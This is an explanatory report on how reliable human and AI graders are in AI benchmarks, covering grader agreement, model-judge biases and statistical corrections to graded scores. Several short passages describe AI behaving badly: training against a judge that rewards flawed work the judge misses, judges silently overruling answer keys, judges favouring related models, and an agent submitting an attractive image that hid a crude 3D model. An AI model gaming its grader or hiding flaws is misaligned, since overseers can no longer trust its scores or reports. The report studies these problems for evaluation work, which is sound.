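If the figure does refer to pairs, it also implies that single graders were too generous. Two graders disagree only when one passes the work and the other fails it, so 5.6% disagreement requires an average pass rate of at least 2.8%. After voting and checking, the six agents' scores averaged 1.75%, so more than a third of single graders' passes must have gone to work that ultimately failed.

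Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success by hand, so false passes are unlikely to have inflated the best agent's published score of 2.5%. Their check for false fails was weaker. Two of the researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no wrong rejections, but with a sample that small, the false-fail rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the best agent's true score would be about 8%, more than three times the published one.

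Remote Labor Index evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling them equal. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one evaluator called a tie and the other didn't. GDPval's agreement figure of 70.8% gives half credit for such cases. By the same rule, the Remote Labor Index would score 56.9 + 37.2 ÷ 2 = 75.5%. Graders compare different things in the two benchmarks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that one set of graders is better.

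Much of the early work was easy to reject. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and spent 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time.

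AI work has since improved a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic then reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The Center's update gives no new agreement figure, and Scale Labs still quotes 94.4% agreement alongside scores far higher than those in the original study.

If pairs of graders agreed 94.4% of the time at a 41.3% pass rate, their agreement would be excellent, with a kappa of 0.88, and the three graders would split on only about 8% of projects. If kappa were instead 0.41, as in the table's 5% row, pairs would agree only 71% of the time and the three graders would split on about 43% of projects. Nobody can judge how reliable the 41.3% figure is without knowing which case is closer to the truth.

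Graders will probably split more often in future. In the Center for AI Safety's newer tests, a second AI agent criticises the work and the first agent revises it before submission, which should remove many obvious flaws. The remaining flaws can be hard to see. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and malformed, but a grader had to open the model to see this. Rechecking every success also takes much more work now, because a score of 41.3% means about 99 successful projects instead of six.

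### Factual claims in DeepFact

When two graders disagree about a slide deck or a bathroom design, no answer key shows who is right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested experts on claims with known answers. The claims came from "deep research" reports, which are long documents that an AI agent writes after searching many sources.

The experts were PhD students who had published in the fields they judged, such as control theory and public health. Each wrote research questions in their field, received AI-written reports in reply, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They judged about 40 claims in each report. The researchers hid test claims among these and told the experts that full payment depended on passing the tests.

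The experts judged only 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Their 39% error rate may not apply to ordinary claims, because the researchers had planted an error in 120 of the test claims, such as a reversed cause and effect or a citation to the wrong source. An expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Of the experts' 56 wrong verdicts, at most 23 were on true claims, since the test had only 23 of them. The experts therefore missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, or 28% to 47%.

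Among the reports' ordinary claims, 27% turned out to be unsupported. An expert who accepted every supported claim would judge about 87% of all these claims correctly even if they missed 47% of the unsupported ones, and anyone relying on the expert would still be exposed to those errors.

The experts then reviewed the verdicts of AI fact-checkers in three more rounds. When a fact-checker's verdict differed from the current one, it had to present evidence, and the expert decided which verdict the evidence better supported. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, as the researchers used stronger fact-checkers.

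Results from the first of these reviews show that the experts did more than copy the AI. They and the fact-checker had initially disagreed on 63 test claims, with the fact-checker right on 40 and the experts on 23. After weighing the evidence, the experts settled 51 of the 63 correctly. Their overall accuracy was 80.4%, compared with the 73% they would have reached by always accepting the fact-checker's verdict.

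Reviewing only the claims on which the expert and the fact-checker disagree misses the mistakes they share. After the first review, 28 test claims still had the wrong verdict, and the expert and the fact-checker had made the same mistake on 16 of them. A different fact-checker might catch some of these, but not if it tends to make the same mistakes.

The three reviews together took only about a third of the experts' total time, because fewer claims remained in dispute each time. Huang and colleagues calculated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if the experts had reviewed a random three quarters of the disputes, and 76.2% if they had reviewed a quarter.

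The test covered 15 reports, with three per expert, which implies only about five experts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people or fields. The study had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

### Why experts disagree

Experts can disagree because one of them overlooked something, because their instructions are ambiguous, or because they have different professional standards. These causes can produce the same agreement figure but require different remedies.

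| Cause | Training and clearer instructions | More graders | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Help a little | Help if most graders notice the problem | Helps most, if someone has noticed the problem |
| Vague standard | Remove much of it | Only average the different readings | Settles the case, and later ones if the ruling goes into the instructions |
| Difference of opinion | Can hide it | Measure it | Replaces it with the adjudicator's opinion |

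The experts' mistakes in DeepFact were mostly oversights. About a month after the reviews, the researchers showed the experts the test claims and explained how they had made them, and the experts confirmed 99.3% of the answers. Experts with real professional objections would not have accepted nearly all of them.

The experts were motivated, since they had chosen familiar material and had money at stake. But Huang and colleagues found in a pilot study that checking a single difficult claim could take hours and that attention faded over a long session. More training is unlikely to fix this fatigue, and shorter sessions and fewer claims per person would probably help more.

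Adding graders and taking a majority vote also does little about errors that are easy to miss. If three graders work independently and each has a 53% chance of spotting an error, the lower estimate from DeepFact, at least two will spot it about 55% of the time, which is barely better than a single grader. But at least one will spot it about 90% of the time. An adjudicator who looks into every split verdict could catch far more errors than a vote, which lets two graders who missed an error overrule the one who found it.

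The extra graders also need expertise in the specific topic they are grading. In the DeepFact pilot, an expert on one part of language-model research was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on another part. When the second grader came from a neighbouring specialty, they often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Graders should therefore give their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

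Vague standards cause disagreement even among careful graders. Huang and colleagues found that graders for older fact-checking datasets had been asked whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s was "remarkable", which has no factual answer. Another claim stated that Lawson was founded in 1975. This is true of the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. Two graders could defend opposite verdicts on this claim, and rewording it would resolve the disagreement.

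The Remote Labor Index team reduced this kind of disagreement by revising its instructions and checking graders' work until agreement on a sample of projects reached at least 85%. Graders learned to excuse minor flaws in the AI's work if the professional's version had similar ones. The team had also tried detailed rubrics for each project. These might have made graders agree more often, but on the wrong verdict, because the team found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional quality, particularly in design.

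Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified and about 8% as too vague. Even when a task is clear, graders can still decide for themselves what matters most in the result. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A grader who cares most about presentation could reasonably choose a different winner from one who checks every calculation.

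Standards also differ between the people who commission work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An employer may well expect more than the Remote Labor Index's "reasonable client", although the two studies also used different tasks. Similarly, the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that their projects had already merged.

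Some disputes can't be resolved with the available evidence. Huang and colleagues looked at 29 claims from SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, where their AI fact-checker disagreed with the recorded human verdict. In 12 cases, the evidence stored with the claim didn't support that verdict. Experts compared the two sides' explanations for the other 17 without knowing which came from the AI. They favoured the human verdict in six cases and the AI's in four. They weren't confident enough to decide the remaining seven, so making an adjudicator choose would have completed the answer key without making it more accurate.

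An evaluator can often find the cause of a disagreement by showing each grader the other's written reasons, without names, and asking both to reconsider separately. A grader who missed a corrupted file will usually admit it. If the graders cite different sentences in the instructions, the instructions need work. If both understand the facts and instructions but still disagree, the evaluator should report the split. Suppose 60 of 100 accountants would accept an AI's financial report and 40 would send it back. A bigger panel would measure that split more precisely, but a single "pass" from an adjudicator would hide the 40% risk that a client's own accountant rejects the report.

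## How reliable AI models are as graders

GDPval's experts needed more than an hour for each comparison, which is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to score a new model every week. Developers therefore use model judges for much of this grading. A judge's reliability depends mostly on what it is asked to decide and whether it is given the correct answer.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

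A model judge takes a prompt containing the task, one or two outputs and the grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Including the right answer in the prompt can make grading much easier.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from accounting. On 1 April, Abigail leases telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for the calendar year. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for April to December is $7,875, of which she still owes $4,875. A judge given this answer only has to look for the two numbers, but without it the judge has to do the accounting itself and may accept a fluent reply that reports the $3,000 payment as the whole expense.

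### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers on three sets of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts picked the better of two chatbot replies or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

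On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below percent agreement. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, can explain only part of it. If the three possible verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, but judges with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.49. Ties probably account for the rest, because the percentages leave out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

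Ties lower agreement between people too. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on AI emotional support, cites the original MT-Bench study, in which people agreed with one another about 63% of the time when ties were counted and 81% when they were excluded. If chance agreement is one third, 63% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. The median kappa among the 21 judges was 0.44, so they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and their low scores are due more to the task than to the judges themselves.

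JudgeBench separated the judges much more clearly. The table shows six of them.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Consistency on repeated MT-Bench runs (alpha) | Verdicts that changed with answer order, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
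| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 7.7% | 25.3% |

In the paper's tables, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, though the abstract gives 14. Rankings on MT-Bench mean little, since neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. But Llama was almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench and 0.59 behind it on JudgeBench, a gap far too large to be noise. A developer who chose Llama for its MT-Bench record would have got a judge that matched JudgeBench's labels only 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

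Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when given the same prompt again. But swapping the order of the two answers changed more than a third of Qwen's JudgeBench verdicts and more than a fifth of Gemini's. Evaluators who only repeated the same prompt would have rated these two judges the most reliable. In their study, Krumdick and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

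None of the 21 judges is newer than March 2026. Norman and colleagues suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so that all the judges were compared on equal terms. Those models might do better with reasoning on.

### Questions the judge can't answer

For *No Free Labels*, finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 replies as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In the comparisons below, each judge picked the correct reply from a pair. The figures are kappas, which measure agreement with the human verdicts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

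| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No answer in the prompt | Its own answer in the prompt | Human-written answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

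Without a correct answer to refer to, Phi 4 graded no better than chance on questions it had itself got wrong. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference didn't help, and giving it GPT-4o's wrong answer made its grading worse. A human-written reference answer fixed most of the problem. With one, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o could without one.

The reference answer given to a judge has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges given its human-confirmed answers had a kappa of 0.61 overall, compared with 0.69 with human-written answers and 0.46 with no reference answer. Answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong lowered kappa to 0.21. Reference answers can easily be wrong by accident, too. When the researchers checked the GPT-4 answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions, 15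 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

Current judges can answer many questions that GPT-4o got wrong. But evaluators write harder questions as models improve, and the most important scores often come from questions that the best models still get wrong. A judge without an answer key is least reliable on those questions.

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the remedy more widely in *Graders Should Cheat*, giving judges information that the models under test didn't have, such as reference answers and grading guidelines. Guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.1% to 94.4%. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, the extra information more than doubled the judge's correlation with the average of five human graders, raising it above that of individual graders. Some of this gain may be circular, because the researchers describe generating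 guidelines from the human ratings the judge had to predict. But the reference answers, which helped most, came with the benchmark.

### Answer keys that contradict the judge

An AI judge can ignore the answer key it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in the keys with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the altered keys. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, one altered key named another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and another named Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that always followed the altered key would score 100%, and one that relied entirely on what it had learned in training would score 0%.

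Randomly altering the answer keys to science questions reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The models often rejected answers that matched the altered key. More explicit instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions, a clear exception to Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the weakness persists in more capable judges. Reasoning training also seems to help, since the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

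Random replacements also overstate the practical danger, because a real mistake in an answer key usually looks plausible. When the wrong answers were plausible, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on the science questions and Llama lost 13.2. The judges also followed altered keys more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, which is reassuring for cases where a key contains news from after a judge's training.

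A judge that overrules a wrong answer key may give the right verdict, as Krumdick and colleagues observed. About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam needed a correction to their wording or answer, so a knowledgeable judge would have good reason to object to some of them. But if the judge overrules the key without saying so, nobody can tell which verdicts came from the key and which from the judge. Evaluators can avoid this by having the judge apply the key as written and flag suspected errors for a person to review.

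### Repeated runs

Other studies found far less consistency than the 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues did. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three on MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. The settings probably explain much of the difference, because Norman and colleagues set the randomness in their judges' output to zero.

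When the three open models checked summaries for factual errors, they were slightly less accurate with randomness turned off than in their ordinary runs on average. A majority vote over three ordinary runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points better than a single run. An evaluator who can run the model three times should therefore use the majority vote and report how often the runs disagreed.

### Bias towards related models and longer answers

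Evidence that judges favour their own work is mixed. In *No Free Labels*, judges passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, especially when they had no human-written answer to compare against. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, likewise agreed with experts less often about OpenAI's strong models. In the DeepMind study, the extra information reduced errors linked to length and formatting but not those linked to self-preference, which went from 43.3% to 45.5%. Those percentages may come from very few cases, since all the figures for judges with the extra information are multiples of one eleventh.

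A newer and larger test found no such bias. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and another based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored the same 303 spreadsheets. An agent running GPT-6 Astra beat one running Fable 5.1 by 11.28 points under the OpenAI judge and 11.58 under the Anthropic judge. If each judge had favoured its own company's model, the gap would have been smaller under the Anthropic judge. The judges' detailed criteria may have left less room for favouritism than a general question about quality would have.

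The length of an answer also seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it did. In *Reliability without Validity*, all 21 judges had a correlation below 0.011 between their verdicts on MT-Bench and the difference in length between the two answers. The result covers one prompt and one benchmark, and a correlation can't separate an unfair preference for length from a fair one, since longer answers are sometimes more complete.

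### Narrow criteria

Judges do best when each verdict concerns one specific, visible feature. The spreadsheet study introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build 101 financial models from scratch. Its 129 criteria include having no typed-in numbers inside formulas. Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, and a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109.

To test the judge, Poeltl and colleagues made two spreadsheets for each of the 109 criteria, one that met the criterion and one into which a task author had inserted a clear violation. The judge graded all 218 spreadsheets three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. It missed 11 of 327 violations (3.4%) and raised one false alarm. Nearly all the mistakes occurred in only one of a spreadsheet's three runs, so a majority vote would have been right on 217 of the 218.

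Planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, because whoever plants an error makes sure it is unambiguous. Experts therefore also graded 12 spreadsheets built by agents, and the researchers compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with the experts' verdicts. The judge was 96.4% accurate but missed 11.1% of violations, more than three times the rate for planted errors. It also wrongly failed 1.82% of the criteria that a spreadsheet met.

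Accuracy fell by less than two points because the agents met most criteria in the real spreadsheets; the published rates imply that they violated about a fifth. If half had been violated, as in the planted test, the same judge would have been about 93.5% accurate. The result is still strong, with a kappa of about 0.88 by the same arithmetic.

Small error rates add up when work is graded on many criteria. With 109 criteria and a 1.82% chance of a false fail on each, a perfect spreadsheet would pass all of them only about 13% of the time (0.9818¹⁰⁹). MBABench-2.0 therefore tolerates a few violations, which lets a perfect spreadsheet pass about 95% of the time. This tolerance also lets some flawed spreadsheets pass, and MBABench-2.0 describes its pass rates as upper bounds.

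Broad criteria are harder to apply. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, found that AI and human ratings agreed closely on whether a reply refused and whether it included external references, but less on whether it was psychologically well grounded. On that last criterion, the AI judge's scores averaged 0.56 points above one human rater's and 0.94 above another's.

### Checkers who see the verdict first

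Many developers validate a judge by asking people to review its verdicts, which can produce flattering results. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used three judges to decide whether cited sources supported claims about brain imaging. A human check of 272 automated verdicts from the project's benchmarks confirmed 261 (96%). The 11 disagreements were all small differences of degree, and in most of them the judge had been too strict.

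However, the check compared each item with its recorded verdict, so the checker apparently knew the judge's decision. A person who reads a reasonable verdict first may accept it even if they would have reached a different one alone. The judges Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also agreed on only 80% of verdicts for claims made with the help of the researchers' own platform, mainly because GPT-5.5 was more lenient. Anyone who agreed with one of them 96% of the time could have agreed with the other at most 84% of the time, so the 96% figure can't apply to both.

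*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) used an even easier test. Five annotators saw the judge's scores and reasoning for 254 criteria and marked each as reasonable or unreasonable. They approved 97.5%. But an annotator could mark a score of 3 as reasonable even if they would have given a 4.

Independent labelling is more informative. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, three people separately labelled 1,000 AI responses, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them. The benchmark's two model judges agreed on 96.3% of a much larger set. Model judges may agree more often than people because they apply the rules more consistently, or because they make the same mistakes.

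### Comparisons with human graders

An AI grader that makes mistakes can still be useful if the person who would otherwise grade makes more. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with non-expert human graders, using expert grades as the standard. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded answers to specialist biology questions.

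On the essays, the human graders' average error was 16% of the scale. GPT-4.1's was 3 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. In biology, its error was 1.5 points lower than the humans', which could easily be chance. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. The study is a pilot with only three people per task, and it doesn't show that a model can replace experts.

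OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians as a grader for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations. GPT-4.1 decides whether each reply meets criteria written by physicians. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, it agreed with physicians' verdicts more closely than the average physician did. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician, but physicians often disagreed about the same criteria, so matching a typical one still leaves considerable room for error.

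Such comparisons are fair only if the judge and the human raters are compared with the same reference. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. But the human figure measures agreement between individual raters, while the judge's figure measures its agreement with the consensus of three. The consensus is easier to match because averaging removes some of the individual raters' errors. If raters correlate at 0.50 with one another, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate at about 0.61 with the average of the other three. A judge that correlated at only 0.50 with that average would be worse than a human rater.

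### When a judge's record carries over

A judge's accuracy on one task is good evidence of its accuracy on another only if both require the same kind of decision. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's record of predicting preferences is a badly misleading guide to how well it judges correctness. The judge must also either have a verified answer key or be able to answer the new questions itself, which an evaluator can test beforehand by having it try them.

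The new outputs should contain errors similar to those the judge was validated on, at a similar rate. A judge validated on crude mistakes may miss subtle ones, as the difference between planted and real spreadsheet errors suggests. The judge's model, prompt and settings should also stay the same, because even changes meant to improve grading can make it worse. When the RAND researchers tuned GPT-4.1's grading prompt on artificial essays, its average error on real ones rose from 13.4% to 20.2%, probably because the tuning had fitted the prompt to quirks of the artificial data.

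A judge's measured error rate is least useful after a developer has trained a model against that judge. If a judge passes 11.1% of flawed outputs and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 90% chance that it passes at least one of 20 flawed versions of a model's work (1 − 0.889²⁰). Training has a similar effect because it rewards whatever the judge passes, including flawed work, which makes the model more likely to produce flaws the judge misses. The score can then rise without the work improving, and the 11.1% measured before training no longer applies.

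The developer can use a different judge for the final score, but that judge may miss the same flaws. The evaluator should therefore measure the false-pass rate again, using grades from people who review a new sample of the trained model's work without having seen either judge's verdicts.

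## How much to discount a graded score

An evaluator who knows how often a grader gives false passes and false fails can calculate how much to adjust a score. The adjustment depends on the score itself, and some graded scores should be adjusted upward.

### The correction formula

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good work and fails 80% of bad work, so it passes the other 20% of bad work by mistake. If t is the true share of good work, the share that the grader passes is

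observed = 0.90t + 0.20(1 − t) = 0.20 + 0.70t.

Rearranging this gives

t = (observed − 0.20) / 0.70.

For any grader that passes a share s of good work and a share f of bad work, the formula is

t = (observed − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Statisticians call s the grader's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity.

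| Observed score | Corrected score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | −16 |
| 60% | 57% | −3 |
| 80% | 86% | +6 |

This grader's false passes and false fails cancel out when two thirds of the work is good. When less of it is good, the grader has more chances to give a false pass, so the score is too high. When more of it is good, false fails outnumber false passes and the score is too low. A flat 10% discount would turn a score of 30% into 27%, still almost twice the true rate, and a score of 80% into 72%, further below the true rate than before.

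False passes distort scores most on hard benchmarks. If a model succeeds on 5% of tasks, this grader would pass it on 23.5%. An observed score below 20% would give a negative corrected score, which means that chance or a wrong estimate of the error rates has affected the result. A grader that passes good and bad work equally often gives no information about quality. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails in this case because s − f is zero.

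METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) adjusts for strict maintainers by dividing a model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human fixes. This is the same formula with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It means counting every rejected human fix as a false fail and assuming that maintainers never accept a bad change. If maintainers also accepted 5% of bad changes, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get (34 − 5) ÷ (68 − 5), or 46%, instead of 50%.

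Uncertainty about the 68% rate matters more. If the true rate is between 55% and 81%, the same model's adjusted score could be from 42% to 62%.

### What the correction costs

Estimating s and f requires trusted graders to label a sample of outputs that the ordinary grader has also scored. The sample needs enough good work and enough bad work, because each rate comes from only one of the two groups. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether titles recommended by AI models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labels for estimating specificity, so the correction produced impossible negative rates in three of four cases.

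Even a much larger sample can be too small to correct a low observed rate reliably. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a model that judged whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. When checked against trusted labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a model with those error rates labelled 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. If it had wrongly accepted one more of the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected figure would be 0.9%.

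The correction also widens the error bars. Dividing by 0.70 multiplies the sampling error by 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43, even if the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. Uncertainty about those rates adds more. Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error as

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f),

where p is the observed score on n outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the labelled sample.

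Suppose the grader above is a model judge that passes 60% of 1,000 outputs. The usual 95% margin of error is ±3.0 points. After the correction, it is ±4.3 points if the judge's error rates are known exactly, and ±8.1 if they are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad outputs. Having the judge score a million outputs would only reduce the ±8.1 to ±6.8, because the error rates would still be estimated from the same 200 labelled outputs.

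The evaluator could instead have ignored the judge and asked the experts to label 200 randomly chosen outputs from the model. That would have given a margin of ±6.9 points, slightly better than the ±8.1 from the judge and the correction together. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous replies. None of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise result than using the same number of human labels to estimate the score directly. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

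Published margins of error can be too narrow for other reasons. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods for calculating them treat the grader's error rates as known. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against treating every verdict in rubric grading as independent. Ten verdicts on each of 100 reports contain less information than 1,000 verdicts on separate reports, because one misunderstanding can affect several verdicts on the same report.

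The correction requires less labeling if the evaluator can reuse the same 200 labels for many models. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the models succeed at very different rates, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same across models, which they often don't.

### Comparing two models

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, grading error does not change their order. The 0.20 in the formula cancels out, and the observed gap is 0.70 times the true one, so a 7-point lead in graded scores corresponds to a true lead of 10 points.

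This rule fails when the judge shows self-preference. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good work from both models, but passes 30% of bad work from model A, which was made by the judge's developer, and only 20% of bad work from model B. If A truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and B on 55%, A scores 60% and B scores 58.5%, so the wrong model leads. Correcting both scores with B's error rates widens A's false lead from 1.5 points to 2.1. Only separate error rates for A and B would restore the right order.

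*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, the judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an s − f of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed Qwen's false lead, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

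Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because a judge from Gemma's own family also ranked Gemma 3 lower. Any judge's error rates can vary between models, regardless of who made them. On the mathematics questions, the small difference in the judge's measured quality between the two models could have been due to chance. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically level. A narrow lead calculated with shared error rates is therefore weak evidence, even when the judge's error rates for the two models look similar.

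Judges do not always favour their own company's models either. In the catalogue study, the judge came from the same company as one of the four recommending models, but it was not shown which model had produced each title. Its estimates were 4.1 points too low for that company's model and 3.9 points too low for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The task may have helped prevent favouritism, since the judge only had to match titles to catalogue entries.

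A judge that is less accurate than the models it scores can rank them in reverse order, even if it favours none of them. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key for marking other models. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on 85, so the better model scores ten points lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, 2024) prove that the order reverses whenever the models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus others.

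A judge can agree with the truth on most outputs and still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees on 85% of outputs for every model, its score for any one model could be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by just under 30 points. To rule out a reversal when the true gap is 2 points, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

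Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw judge scores often report statistically significant differences that don't exist. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of a false difference was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, probably because even a small consistent bias stands out when a judge has little random error.

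### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a judge with expert labels, and it needs no division by s − f. Experts label a random sample of outputs from the model being scored. The evaluator then adjusts the judge's score by the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the other outputs + (experts' pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample).

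Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 outputs. On 200 other outputs that experts also graded, the judge passes 61% and the experts pass 57%. Subtracting that 4-point gap from 60% gives an estimate of 56%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the experts' verdicts poorly. With the judge described above, PPI++ would have a margin of error of about ±5.2 points, compared with ±6.9 for the 200 expert labels alone.

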